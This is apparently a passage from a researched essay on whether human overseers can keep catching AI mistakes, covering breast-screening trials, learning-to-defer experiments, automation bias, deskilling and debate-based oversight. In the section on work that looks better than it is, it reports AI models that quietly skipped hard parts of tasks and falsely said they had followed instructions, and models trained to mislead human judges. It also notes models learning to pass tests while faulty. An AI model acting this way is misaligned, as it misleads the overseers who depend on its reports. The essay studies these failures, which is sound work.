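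But reviewing the programs after the tests is harder. Suppose a reviewer notices 90 percent of the faults that the tests can detect and 30 percent of the rest. Without the tests, the reviewer finds 72 + 6 = 78 of the 100 faults, or one for every 13 programs read. After the tests, the reviewer finds about 3.6 + 6 = 9.6 of the remaining 24, or one for every 96 programs. The reviewer's success rate drops from 78 to 40 percent with no change in skill, and the reviewer comes across far fewer faults to learn from.

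The company still does best by using both the tests and the reviewer, which together let about 14 faults through, compared with 22 for the reviewer alone and 24 for the tests alone. If it dropped the reviewer because of the 2.6 percent error rate, it would ship more faults than it did before it had any tests. Counting faults also ignores how much harm each one does. If an invisible fault does ten times as much harm as a visible one, the tests remove 76 percent of the faults but only 27 percent of the harm.

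The example assumes that the number of invisible faults stays at 20. If developers also train the AI system on the results of these tests, it may learn to write programs that pass them despite being faulty, and the number could grow.

### Breast screening with AI

Some medical systems already use AI to sort cases by difficulty, and breast cancer screening offers the best evidence on how well people then do. In Sweden's national program, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard double reading or to a procedure supported by AI:

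1. An AI system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, which made up more than 90 percent of the total.
3. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, about 7 percent of the total.
4. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 and above, they could also switch on marks that highlighted suspicious areas, after a first look without them.

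Radiologists made every decision about whether to recall a woman for more tests. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports how much reading they did and how many cancers they found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) covers the next two years. The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled round. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts.

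| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

In the trial, radiologists using AI did 44 percent fewer readings and found 29 percent more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), a difference that could be due to chance. The trial therefore showed that screening with AI was not much worse on this measure, but did not show that it was better.

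Sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that screening found, rose from 73.8 to 80.5 percent. Most of this rise came from finding additional cancers, since the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, the ones that appeared within two years. Most of the extra cancers would probably not have been found until the next screening round or later. Finding them early may save lives, but it may also lead to treatment for some that would never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found that the extra cancers were mainly small invasive ones, with no increase in the low-grade, noninvasive kind that doctors worry most about treating unnecessarily.

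The AI system's sorting heavily concentrated the cancers in the high-scoring examinations. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) analyzed the first 80,000 women and reported one detected cancer for every 14 examinations that scored 10, compared with about one in 5,000 for scores of 1 to 7. The researchers had asked radiologists to recall every woman in the top 1 percent by risk, except for obvious false alarms. The radiologists recalled only 39 percent of those flagged, so they did not simply follow the AI system on the riskiest cases.

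Other screening programs have had similar results. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* (2025) reports that detection in Denmark rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 women after screeners began using AI, and that detection in Germany was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither program assigned women at random, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

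MASAI is encouraging, but its radiologists had advantages that the people in the original argument lack. One radiologist still read each low-risk examination, so they kept their easy cases. They also kept their feedback, because further tests soon show whether a recalled woman has cancer, and the cancer registry eventually shows which cancers screening missed. Hernström and colleagues suggest that this feedback may have helped the radiologists learn to work with AI, because the increase in detection grew from 20 percent among the first 80,000 women to 29 percent in the whole trial. The growth could also be chance. Because the radiologists received the sorting, the scores and the marks together, the trial can't show how much each contributed.

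### When AI hands a case over

MASAI used a fixed score to send each examination to one or two readers. A more flexible method, *learning to defer*, trains a model to decide which cases to handle itself and which to give to a person. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, compared it with a simpler system that hands over a case whenever the model is unsure. Their model also takes account of the person's chance of being right. It keeps an X-ray if its own chance is 70 percent and the doctor's is 60 percent. It hands one over if its chance is 90 percent and the doctor's is 97 percent, although that case is easier for both. In their tests, learning to defer was more accurate than the simpler system whatever share of cases it handed over.

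Such a system therefore need not give people the hardest cases. But designers usually predict its accuracy from judgments people made while working alone, assuming the same people will do equally well on the cases it hands over. Several experiments have tested this assumption.

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) used photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti, some of which show an animal and some only grass. In earlier data, individual volunteers had classified 96.1 percent of photographs correctly, and the AI system 97.2 percent. The researchers built a system that would hand over 1 percent of photographs to people, and expected it to do better than people or the AI system alone. They then showed 198 new participants 80 of the handed-over photographs, and the participants were right only 58.4 percent of the time.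 When participants saw a message that the AI system had deferred, their accuracy rose to 61.9 percent, perhaps because they looked harder.

The 96 and 58 percent figures can't be compared directly, because the participants were different people and the researchers had chosen photographs so that the AI system would be right about half of them. Still, the figures show that an excellent average is a poor guide to performance on the few cases that a person has to decide. People also tended to fail where the AI system failed. They did about as well as chance on the photographs it had classified wrongly, so they could offer little protection against its mistakes.

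*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) compared decisions about the same kinds of case with and without deferral. The study gave 259 clinicians descriptions of real hospital patients who were struggling to breathe. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, a combination of these or none, and each condition had its own treatment. Every clinician chose treatments for three patients unaided and six with AI. The AI system showed half the clinicians all its predictions. For the rest, it withheld the wrong ones, along with a few right ones, and displayed a message that it deferred to the clinician. The results below are only for the conditions on which it would have deferred.

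| | Unaided | AI prediction shown, mostly wrong | AI defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Deferral removed the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. The fall in overall accuracy from 62 to 55 percent could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant. Some clinicians may have taken deferral to mean that the patient didn't have the condition, although all of them had confirmed beforehand that it didn't. Missed treatments rose by 2 percentage points among clinicians who had used similar tools before and by 13 among the others, so experience may help.

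Everyone treated the unaided patients first, so tiredness may explain part of the drop. The researchers also used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. No hospital could do this, so a real system would sometimes show a wrong prediction.

The clinicians hardly noticed that these patients were difficult. On a scale from 1 ("not at all difficult") to 4, they rated the unaided cases 1.17 on average, although they got 38 percent of the decisions wrong. Deferral raised the average only to 1.27. The researchers did not measure confidence in each decision, but the ratings fit the hard-easy effect. They suggest that experienced people may not recognize the cases on which their judgment is weak.

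Deferral can also give people an unusual mix of cases. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) asked 226 people to classify 150 pictures of galaxies as smooth or not. The share of smooth galaxies was 10, 50 or 90 percent, depending on the participant. People correctly classified 72 percent of the smooth galaxies when half the pictures were smooth, but only 62 percent when 90 percent were. They were also less accurate on the galaxies that weren't smooth when those were the more common kind.

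Pesenti and colleagues think that participants expected a balanced mix and began to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times in a row, much as students do when the correct answer on a multiple-choice test is "B" five times running. In the unbalanced groups, the longer such a run had lasted, the more often participants were wrong when they changed their answer. The participants were paid volunteers who got no feedback. Telling them about the mix might have prevented the problem.

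*Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025) describes a more positive result from a 2023 experiment by Patrick Hemmer and colleagues. People performed better and were more satisfied when AI chose which cases to give them, whether or not they knew it was choosing. Deferral can therefore help people if it sends them cases that suit them.

### Watching for rare mistakes

Someone who receives a case from AI has to solve it, but many overseers instead watch a stream of mostly correct AI output for mistakes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls the first job *handover* and the second *error detection*. Two well-known weaknesses of human attention matter mainly for error detection.

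People miss things more often when those things are rare, which is called the *low-prevalence effect*. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16 percent when one in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything stop looking sooner and become more reluctant to report a find.

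The effect also occurs among experts at work. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12 percent.

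Sorting by AI can make people better at the difficult cases. MASAI's radiologists knew that cancer was far more common among examinations the AI scored 10, and Lång and colleagues hoped that knowing this would help them miss fewer cancers there and raise fewer false alarms among the low scores. Systems that learn to defer often concentrate rare cases too. Pesenti and colleagues trained three of them on chest X-rays, of which about 3 percent showed a collapsed lung. When the systems passed 10 percent of all images to a person, those included between 38 and 48 percent of the images with a collapsed lung. If collapsed lungs were as common in the new images as in the training set, roughly 12 to 16 percent of the images a person saw would show one.

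The tests in the programming example have the opposite effect. They make mistakes rarer for the reviewer by reducing the error rate from 10 to 2.6 percent, and better AI would make them rarer still. Wolfe and colleagues studied pictures, and reading code or a research plan may be different. But if the same pattern holds, the share of invisible faults the reviewer catches, currently 30 percent, would fall as the tests improved.

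The other weakness is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when other information shows it is wrong. Participants in both Jabbour's and Bondi's experiments showed it. The accuracy of Jabbour's clinicians fell from 62 to 50 percent after they saw mostly wrong predictions. In Bondi's experiment, people's accuracy on photographs that the AI system had misclassified was 41.9 percent when they saw only its answer, and about 51 percent in the other conditions.

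Someone who reviews mostly correct output has to catch rare mistakes and resist automation bias, because every item comes with an answer. Someone who gets only the hard cases, without the AI system's answer, largely avoids both problems but faces those found in the deferral experiments: misinterpreting the absence of an answer, expecting the wrong mix of cases, and the difficulty of the cases. Showing the AI system's best guess with a deferred case can bring automation bias back.

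A reviewer has to read a finished program or report to judge it, so the AI system's answer can't be hidden from them. The reviewer will usually have seen many good answers from the same system.

### Work that looks better than it is

The medical and wildlife experiments used AI systems that gave short answers, such as a risk score or "no animal". Newer systems write whole reports and programs, which can look more complete than they are. In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research described seeing this himself, mainly with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 4.6. When he asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published study, it often skipped large parts of the work without saying so in its report. It tended to skip the parts that were harder to do, which were also harder to check automatically. If he asked directly whether it had followed all the instructions, it usually answered immediately that it had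 not.

He also found that reviews by a second AI model could be a poor guide to how much work was done, partly because runs that involved cheating accomplished less but looked better. People might produce similar results if their manager paid bonuses based on how finished a report looked.

Greenblatt estimated that, on tasks like his own, there was about a 70 percent chance that this behavior would be greatly reduced within a year, by April 2027, and about a 45 percent chance that it would almost disappear. He thought it very likely that similar problems would persist on tasks so hard to check that experts often disagree about them. He noted that he gave the models unusually long and difficult tasks, on which such behavior is more common. Anthropic has since released newer models.

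In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained language models to win approval, then gave people only a few minutes to judge each answer. The training made the models' answers more convincing but no more accurate. People accepted wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and 18 points on programming problems.

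This result is weaker evidence than it first seemed. The models were small even for 2024. In 2025, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll reexamined the code and reported errors that had made the training unusually easy to game. When they corrected one of the experiments, they did not find the effect. They did not dispute the general argument that models trained on human approval are rewarded for work that looks good, but that argument needs evidence from other studies.

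A reviewer's confidence may be a poor guide to the quality of the work. In a small experiment on people doing unfamiliar work with AI, *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) found that participants who were more comfortable delegating to AI ended up much more confident in the result (ρ = 0.68), but their results were no more complete or valid than those of other participants.

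### Do human reviewers improve the result?

People can be imperfect reviewers and still improve on what AI does alone. The largest study of this question, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024) by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone.

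Whether people and AI did better together than either did alone depended on which was better to begin with. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, AI alone 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent. The combination did worse than AI alone because people too often overruled AI when it was right. In another experiment, on identifying birds, people scored 81 percent, AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. The people who knew more about birds than the AI system did were also better at telling when to trust it.

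That pattern is bad news for anyone who supervises AI systems more capable than themselves, but average accuracy is not always the right measure for an overseer. A reviewer who wrongly blocks ten harmless programs and stops one that would have leaked every customer's data lowers accuracy but may still be very useful. Gaube and colleagues accordingly judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

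The experiments are also old, published between 2020 and mid-2023. Margondai and colleagues point out that most predate today's leading language models and often used simple systems that sorted items into categories. The experiments' results varied so much that the average is a poor guide to any particular arrangement. Only three gave people and AI separate parts of a task, as systems that defer to people do.

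A newer example, from mammography, is more favorable. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) describes another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, which compared different combinations of readers on the same women. AI alone found 98 percent as many cancers as two radiologists, and one radiologist with AI found 104 percent as many. Adding the radiologist therefore seems to have helped a little.

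Governments often require human review without first finding out whether it works. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies calling for people to oversee government algorithms, for example in courts and welfare offices. He compared the policies with research on what people can do, and concluded that people generally cannot provide the oversight expected of them. He argued that such policies can make matters worse, because they make a faulty algorithm seem safe and leave its reviewer to take the blame for its mistakes.

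Most of the research Green relied on concerned simple risk scores, such as a defendant's estimated chance of committing another crime. It does not prove that people would be equally poor at reviewing a modern system's written reasoning, which gives them more to check but may also be more persuasive. Green's main proposal does not depend on the type of system. He would require an agency to show evidence that its own staff can oversee an algorithm before it uses one with human oversight.

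## Do overseers keep their skill and train successors?

Green proposes that agencies test their reviewers before relying on them. Such a test measures only the reviewers' current skill. Its result goes out of date if they lose skill from lack of practice, or if they retire and nobody has learned to replace them.

Those would be changes in the people, whereas a composition effect changes only the cases they see. At the imaginary insurance desk, where AI took over the quick judgments, the company could tell the two apart by giving the staff some quick judgments again. If they are still right 95 percent of the time, they have lost no skill on that kind of case.

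The claim that automation erodes oversight also depends on the premise that doing checkable work builds the skill people use on uncheckable work. If this is false, AI could take over all the checkable work without making people less skilled at the rest.

### Does checkable work train people for the rest?

Catalini and colleagues build this premise into a formula for how a person's expertise grows:

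growth in expertise = δ × E^γ × P^(1−γ) − d × S

Here E is time spent on study, P is time spent on practice, S is the person's existing expertise, and d is the rate at which it fades. δ sets the overall pace of learning. Practice includes measurable work, which counts in full, and simulations, which count for less if they are unrealistic. γ, between 0 and 1, measures how theoretical the field is. Catalini and colleagues give theoretical physics as an example of a field with a high γ and entrepreneurship as one with a low γ.

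Suppose a trainee switches from five hours each of study and practice a week to nine hours of study and one of practice. In a theoretical field with γ = 0.8, the trainee gains new expertise 16 percent faster. In a practical field with γ = 0.2, the rate falls by 69 percent.

The formula assumes that measurable work builds the expertise people need for unmeasurable work, so it can't test that premise. The premise is more plausible in some professions than in others.

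On a routine flight, an airline pilot has to keep track of the aircraft's position and plan the next steps. An emergency requires the same skills under pressure, so routine flying is good practice for it. But the outcome of an emergency is soon clear, so pilots are evidence only that routine work prepares people for rare work, not for work whose results are hard to check.

Radiologists plausibly learn what normal looks like by reading thousands of normal scans, and they need that knowledge to judge ambiguous ones. But a hospital could also teach it with old scans whose outcomes are known.

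The premise fits programmers best. They learn to follow what code does through years of debugging, and a reviewer needs that ability to spot a security flaw that the tests miss. It is less clear that debugging teaches them which product to build.

A mathematician's least checkable judgment is which problem deserves years of work. Proving theorems probably helps to develop that judgment, but a student can still prove a theorem that AI has already proved, just as students work through textbook exercises that others have solved. This practice is at risk only if nobody will pay for the student's time. Pilots, radiologists and programmers get much of their practice by doing work that somebody needs done, so they can lose that practice as soon as a machine does the work.

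### Pilots and cockpit automation

Lack of practice affects some skills much more than others. In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots could still read the instruments and handle the controls well, but were significantly worse at remembering procedures and keeping track of the flight.

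Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, asked whether pilots who fly regularly, but with automation, show the same pattern. They put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, who had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, in a simulator and turned off parts of the automation. Only two said they at least sometimes practiced with the automation off, and none still practiced navigating without the flight computer.

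The pilots' control of the aircraft was mostly intact. When they flew arrivals by hand along a route stored in the computer, they missed 5 of 48 assigned altitudes by more than 300 feet, with an average error of 732 feet. When they had to navigate without the computer, they missed 5 of 32, with an average error of 4,686 feet. An error that large looks more like a forgotten step than imprecise flying. The pilots also had trouble recognizing faulty instruments when the researchers secretly disabled the automatic warnings.

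These weaker skills, keeping track of what a system is doing and noticing when it goes wrong, are the ones an overseer needs. The pilots did not all lose them equally. About every two minutes, Casner and colleagues asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Their minds were on something other than the flight 20 percent of the time with the autopilot on, and 7 percent when they flew by hand without its guidance. Pilots whose minds wandered less under automation tended to do better on the cognitive tasks. Paying close attention to the automation may preserve some skill, although the study can't rule out that better pilots simply pay more attention.

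Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once. All 16 said they had received considerable training in the older way of navigating, so a loss of skill probably explains their mistakes, but nobody had measured how well they used to navigate that way.

### Doctors who work with and without AI

Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced AI for colonoscopy. Doctors use colonoscopy to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and the AI marks suspected growths on their screen. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4 percent) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4 percent), according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical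 reasoning. The review found no other direct evidence of doctors losing skill after using AI.

Margondai and colleagues summarize the published objections to the study. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas they have, which may explain some of the fall. The study did not report how long doctors spent looking, and it included only 19 doctors. Two secondary outcomes, the number of adenomas per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly, though a real loss of skill would be expected to lower both. But a study of this size could easily miss a fall in the detection of advanced growths, because they are rarer, and this weakens the last objection.

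A larger Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases. The figures below give the share of patients in whom the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimeters.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
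|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Afterward, neither they nor the experienced doctors performed significantly better or worse than before. Individual results varied, with three of the six experienced doctors finding fewer growths than before and three finding more.

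Both studies may be right. The doctors in Budzyń's study were still using AI for other patients when they did the unassisted colonoscopies, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest any loss may be temporary. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when AI was marking growths, a habit they might drop once the marks are gone. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from AI, so they may never have come to depend on it.

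Both studies' results are consistent with a small loss in detection. In Budzyń's study, the odds of finding an adenoma after AI's introduction were 0.69 times the odds before (95 percent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the corresponding figure for growths of at least 5 millimeters was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). The intervals overlap, although the studies counted different things.

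AI may even help train successors in this field. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later did better colonoscopies than those who trained without it. But the study used past records of only six doctors. Finding growths also gives a learner quick feedback, so the result may not apply to work where feedback is slower.

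### Learning with AI help

People who learn a skill with AI from the start may never develop the proficiency that the older pilots and doctors had. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes the most relevant trial. The researchers asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a programming library that none of them had used, and randomly gave half of them an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50 percent and the other group averaged 67 percent (InfoQ, 2026). The AI group did not complete the tasks significantly faster.

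The largest difference was on questions about debugging. Programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone, which Shen and Tamkin think is how they learned. How people used the assistant also made a great difference. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 members of the AI group into six patterns of use.

| How they used AI | People | Average quiz score |
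|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed everything over | 4 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69 percent, roughly the same as the programmers without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33 percent. But people chose their own way of working, so those who scored well may already have been more curious or more able.

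The trial shows that people can finish a task with AI and learn much less from it, but not that anyone lost a skill they already had. The programmers took the quiz right after about half an hour of work, and its questions had known answers, so it can't show what they would have missed in a real review. The assistant was a chatbot based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with agents, which require fewer questions from the user.

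Working programmers report doing less of the kind of practice that helped in the trial. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience Between Developing Software With and Without AI* (2026), engineers said that with AI they were less likely to break a large problem into parts or step through code with a debugger.

AI seems to harm learning when it gives students answers, rather than whenever they use it. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested this in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey who were practicing mathematics. Students using a version of GPT-4 that would give the answers did 48 percent better than students without AI while practicing, but 17 percent worse on an exam they took without it. Students using a version that gave hints written with teachers' help did 127 percent better while practicing, but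 only about as well as students without AI on the exam.

Other tutoring results are more positive. Gregory Kestin and colleagues (2025) found that students in a Harvard physics course learned more, in less time, from an AI tutor that took them through problems step by step than from an active class with a teacher.

Earlier fears about calculators mostly proved wrong. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, by Hembree and Dessart (1986) and Ellington (2003), which combined 79 and 54 classroom studies respectively. Both found that calculators generally improved students' mathematical skills. But Hembree and Dessart also found that sustained calculator use alongside ordinary teaching seemed to harm basic skills in fourth grade. Ellington found clear gains when students could use calculators on the test, and mixed results but no sign of harm when they could not.

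A student with a calculator still has to decide what to calculate. An AI system can decide that too, then carry out the work and explain the result. Margondai and colleagues leave open whether this makes AI different from earlier tools. The calculator studies show that a school can automate a skill without students losing it, if the school keeps teaching it. An employer has less reason to keep teaching a skill, because it pays for finished work.

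### Where the next experts come from

Catalini and colleagues argue that employers will stop providing the practice, a problem they call the *missing junior loop*. Junior staff traditionally learned by doing routine work beside experts, who showed them which details matter. Once AI does that work more cheaply, each firm saves money by hiring fewer juniors, and the profession later runs short of people who can check what AI does. A firm that trained juniors anyway would bear the cost, while its competitors could hire them once they became experts.

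Their second mechanism, the *codifier's curse*, affects existing experts. When a lawyer corrects an AI system's contract, the correction can become training data, and the next version may handle that kind of clause without the lawyer. In the model, AI's stock of knowledge grows in proportion to the time experts spend on such work. A lawyer who refuses to help gains little, because another lawyer will take the fee.

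The curse reduces the demand for experts, but in the formula for expertise, they don't lose skill when AI learns from them. The curse is also strongest where the expert's corrections are reliably right. On uncheckable work, the corrections show only what the expert thinks, so a system trained on them learns to agree with the expert even when the expert is wrong. Studying the same corrections could help juniors learn, if their employer allowed it.

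The best American data fit the first mechanism better than the second. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81), compared with 15 percent lower a year earlier. The gap arose mainly because employers hired fewer young people, and experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

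Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may be taking over the "checkable, process-intensive tasks" that used to justify hiring beginners. They stress that their figures do not show that AI caused the gap. Some of the gap opened before ChatGPT, it shrinks when they account for occupations' education requirements, and it is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys.

The evidence from France is mixed. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reports that since the end of 2022, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the shortfall at 75,000 permanent contracts a year. But fewer contracts are ending too, and firms that use AI intensively employ about as many people as other firms. If young employees also stay longer, a firm could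 hire fewer of them each year and still have as many learning the job.

Even if AI caused all of the American gap, the gap would not yet be evidence of a shortage of competent overseers. Today's overseers learned their jobs before these systems existed, and their employment has not fallen in the same way. If firms hire fewer 23-year-olds in 2026, they will have fewer senior reviewers to draw on in perhaps 2036. Many of the affected jobs, such as those in customer service, rarely led to reviewing AI systems.

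A profession also needs far fewer senior reviewers than juniors. Suppose it used to hire 100 juniors a year and eventually promoted 10 of them to senior reviewer. If it now hires 81, it can still fill those 10 positions by promoting 12 percent of its juniors instead of 10 percent. This would not work if hiring fell close to zero, or if the juniors learned much less.

Hiring figures don't measure how much juniors learn. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) interviewed 13 junior software developers, most of whom said that learning with AI was shallower than learning by reading and trial and error. Twelve had stopped asking senior colleagues how to implement something, because AI answered those questions. They still asked about project conventions, business rules and the software's overall design. Answering these questions could be a better use of seniors' time, since the subjects are harder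 to check, but juniors who have written less code themselves may understand the answers less well.

A company could run short of oversight even if it keeps all its competent overseers, because a shortage also depends on how much there is to oversee. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines an *oversight gap* as the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. Automation could narrow the gap by freeing researchers from routine work, or widen it by producing more experiments than they can review. Researchers who do less hands-on work could also lose the detailed knowledge of their systems that they need to find errors.

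### Does overseeing wear down the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising AI agents weakens the attention, critical judgment and subject knowledge that supervision requires ("oversight degrades the overseer"). If they are right, experienced staff would not be a lasting reserve of overseers, because they would lose their skill by doing the job. Catalini and colleagues make a milder assumption in their formula. They do not count time spent on verification as practice, so an expert who only verifies gains no new skill and slowly loses existing skill.

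Mitchell and colleagues have good evidence that people often supervise agents badly. Users who must approve one action after another stop paying close attention. Experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. These are failures of attention and method, however, and someone who reviews badly when tired may still have the skill to review well after rest.

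Their evidence for a lasting loss of ability is thinner. It includes surveys, users' own accounts, and a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people while they wrote essays with AI. That study had 54 participants, and critics have published a comment on problems in its analysis. Brain activity during a task also doesn't show what the same people could do without AI a month later. Much of the research concerns people who used AI for their own work, which is different from supervising a system that works by itself.

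Mitchell and colleagues then extrapolate to a feedback loop. Tired overseers approve plans that are easy to skim, developers treat the approvals as a sign of success, and training produces agents whose plans are even easier to skim. Each step is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential" and do not show it happening in a real system. Approvals by tired overseers would be enough to start the loop, even without any permanent loss of skill.

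Mitchell and colleagues argue against expecting users to adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They say that a search engine returns documents for people to judge, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorize as it works, and that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up. This is a good reason not to count on adaptation, but it does not show that overseers are getting worse. A direct test would measure how well the same people work without AI before and after months of supervising agents. The colonoscopy studies come closest, but the doctors in them still carried out every examination themselves.

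## What scalable oversight proposals ask of human judges

How much it matters if overseers lose skill depends on what they have to judge. An unaided reviewer must decide whether an AI system's whole program or research plan is sound. Scalable oversight methods use AI to give the reviewer a smaller or easier question. If such a method works, the judges' answers could be quick to check even when the AI system's own work isn't. The premise that people are left with poor feedback would then be false for these judges.

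### Is checking easier than producing?

Most of these methods assume that people can check work more easily than they can produce it. Christiano notes that reviewing a paper takes less effort than writing one, that investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it, and that people can tell an app is useful without knowing how to program. Computer science seems to support the assumption, since most computer scientists believe that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly take far longer to solve.

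The alignment researcher John Wentworth replied, in a 2022 exchange with Christiano, that the belief that checking is easier than solving applies only to problems whose solutions are quick to check. For other problems, checking can be harder. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no method can tell for every possible program whether it will stop. Wentworth thinks everyday examples have the same bias, because people tend to outsource the jobs they can check, and those are the ones that come to mind. Reviewing papers also seems easy only because nobody expects a reviewer to catch every mistake.

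Christiano answered that he could refuse work he didn't understand. If he asked for a program that stops and got one he couldn't follow, he would send it back. He agreed that flaws can be hard to find, since an attacker can hide one in a single place while the checker has to look everywhere. But he thought people can usually confirm a flaw once someone has found it. He had looked at entries to a contest for hiding malicious behavior in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could quickly recognize the tricks when shown them. Wentworth was less sure, and cited jury trials, where a lawyer can expose a hole in the other side's case and the jury may still miss it.

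They may both be right about different kinds of work. A hacker can prove that a security flaw exists by using it to break in, but nobody can show as directly that a research agenda will fail. Oversight methods that use AI to look for flaws rely only on Christiano's narrower claim that people can confirm a flaw after AI has found it.

### Debate

In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. Training rewards whichever system the judge believes. If lies are harder to defend than to expose, both systems should learn to argue honestly.

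Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example from programming:

1. One AI system writes a large change to a program. Its opponent claims that a function in it returns the wrong value for a certain input.
2. The author traces the function step by step to show that the value is right.
3. The opponent disputes one step, which relies on a library of ready-made code.
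4. The author cites the library's documentation. The opponent replies that the company runs a different version.
5. The judge looks up the version.

The judge settles the dispute without understanding the rest of the change. Beth Barnes, who ran early experiments on debate, described this on the podcast AXRP (2021) as following one path down a tree of questions to something a person can check. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that if both sides argue perfectly, the amount the judge has to read grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size, so doubling the problem adds a small fixed amount.

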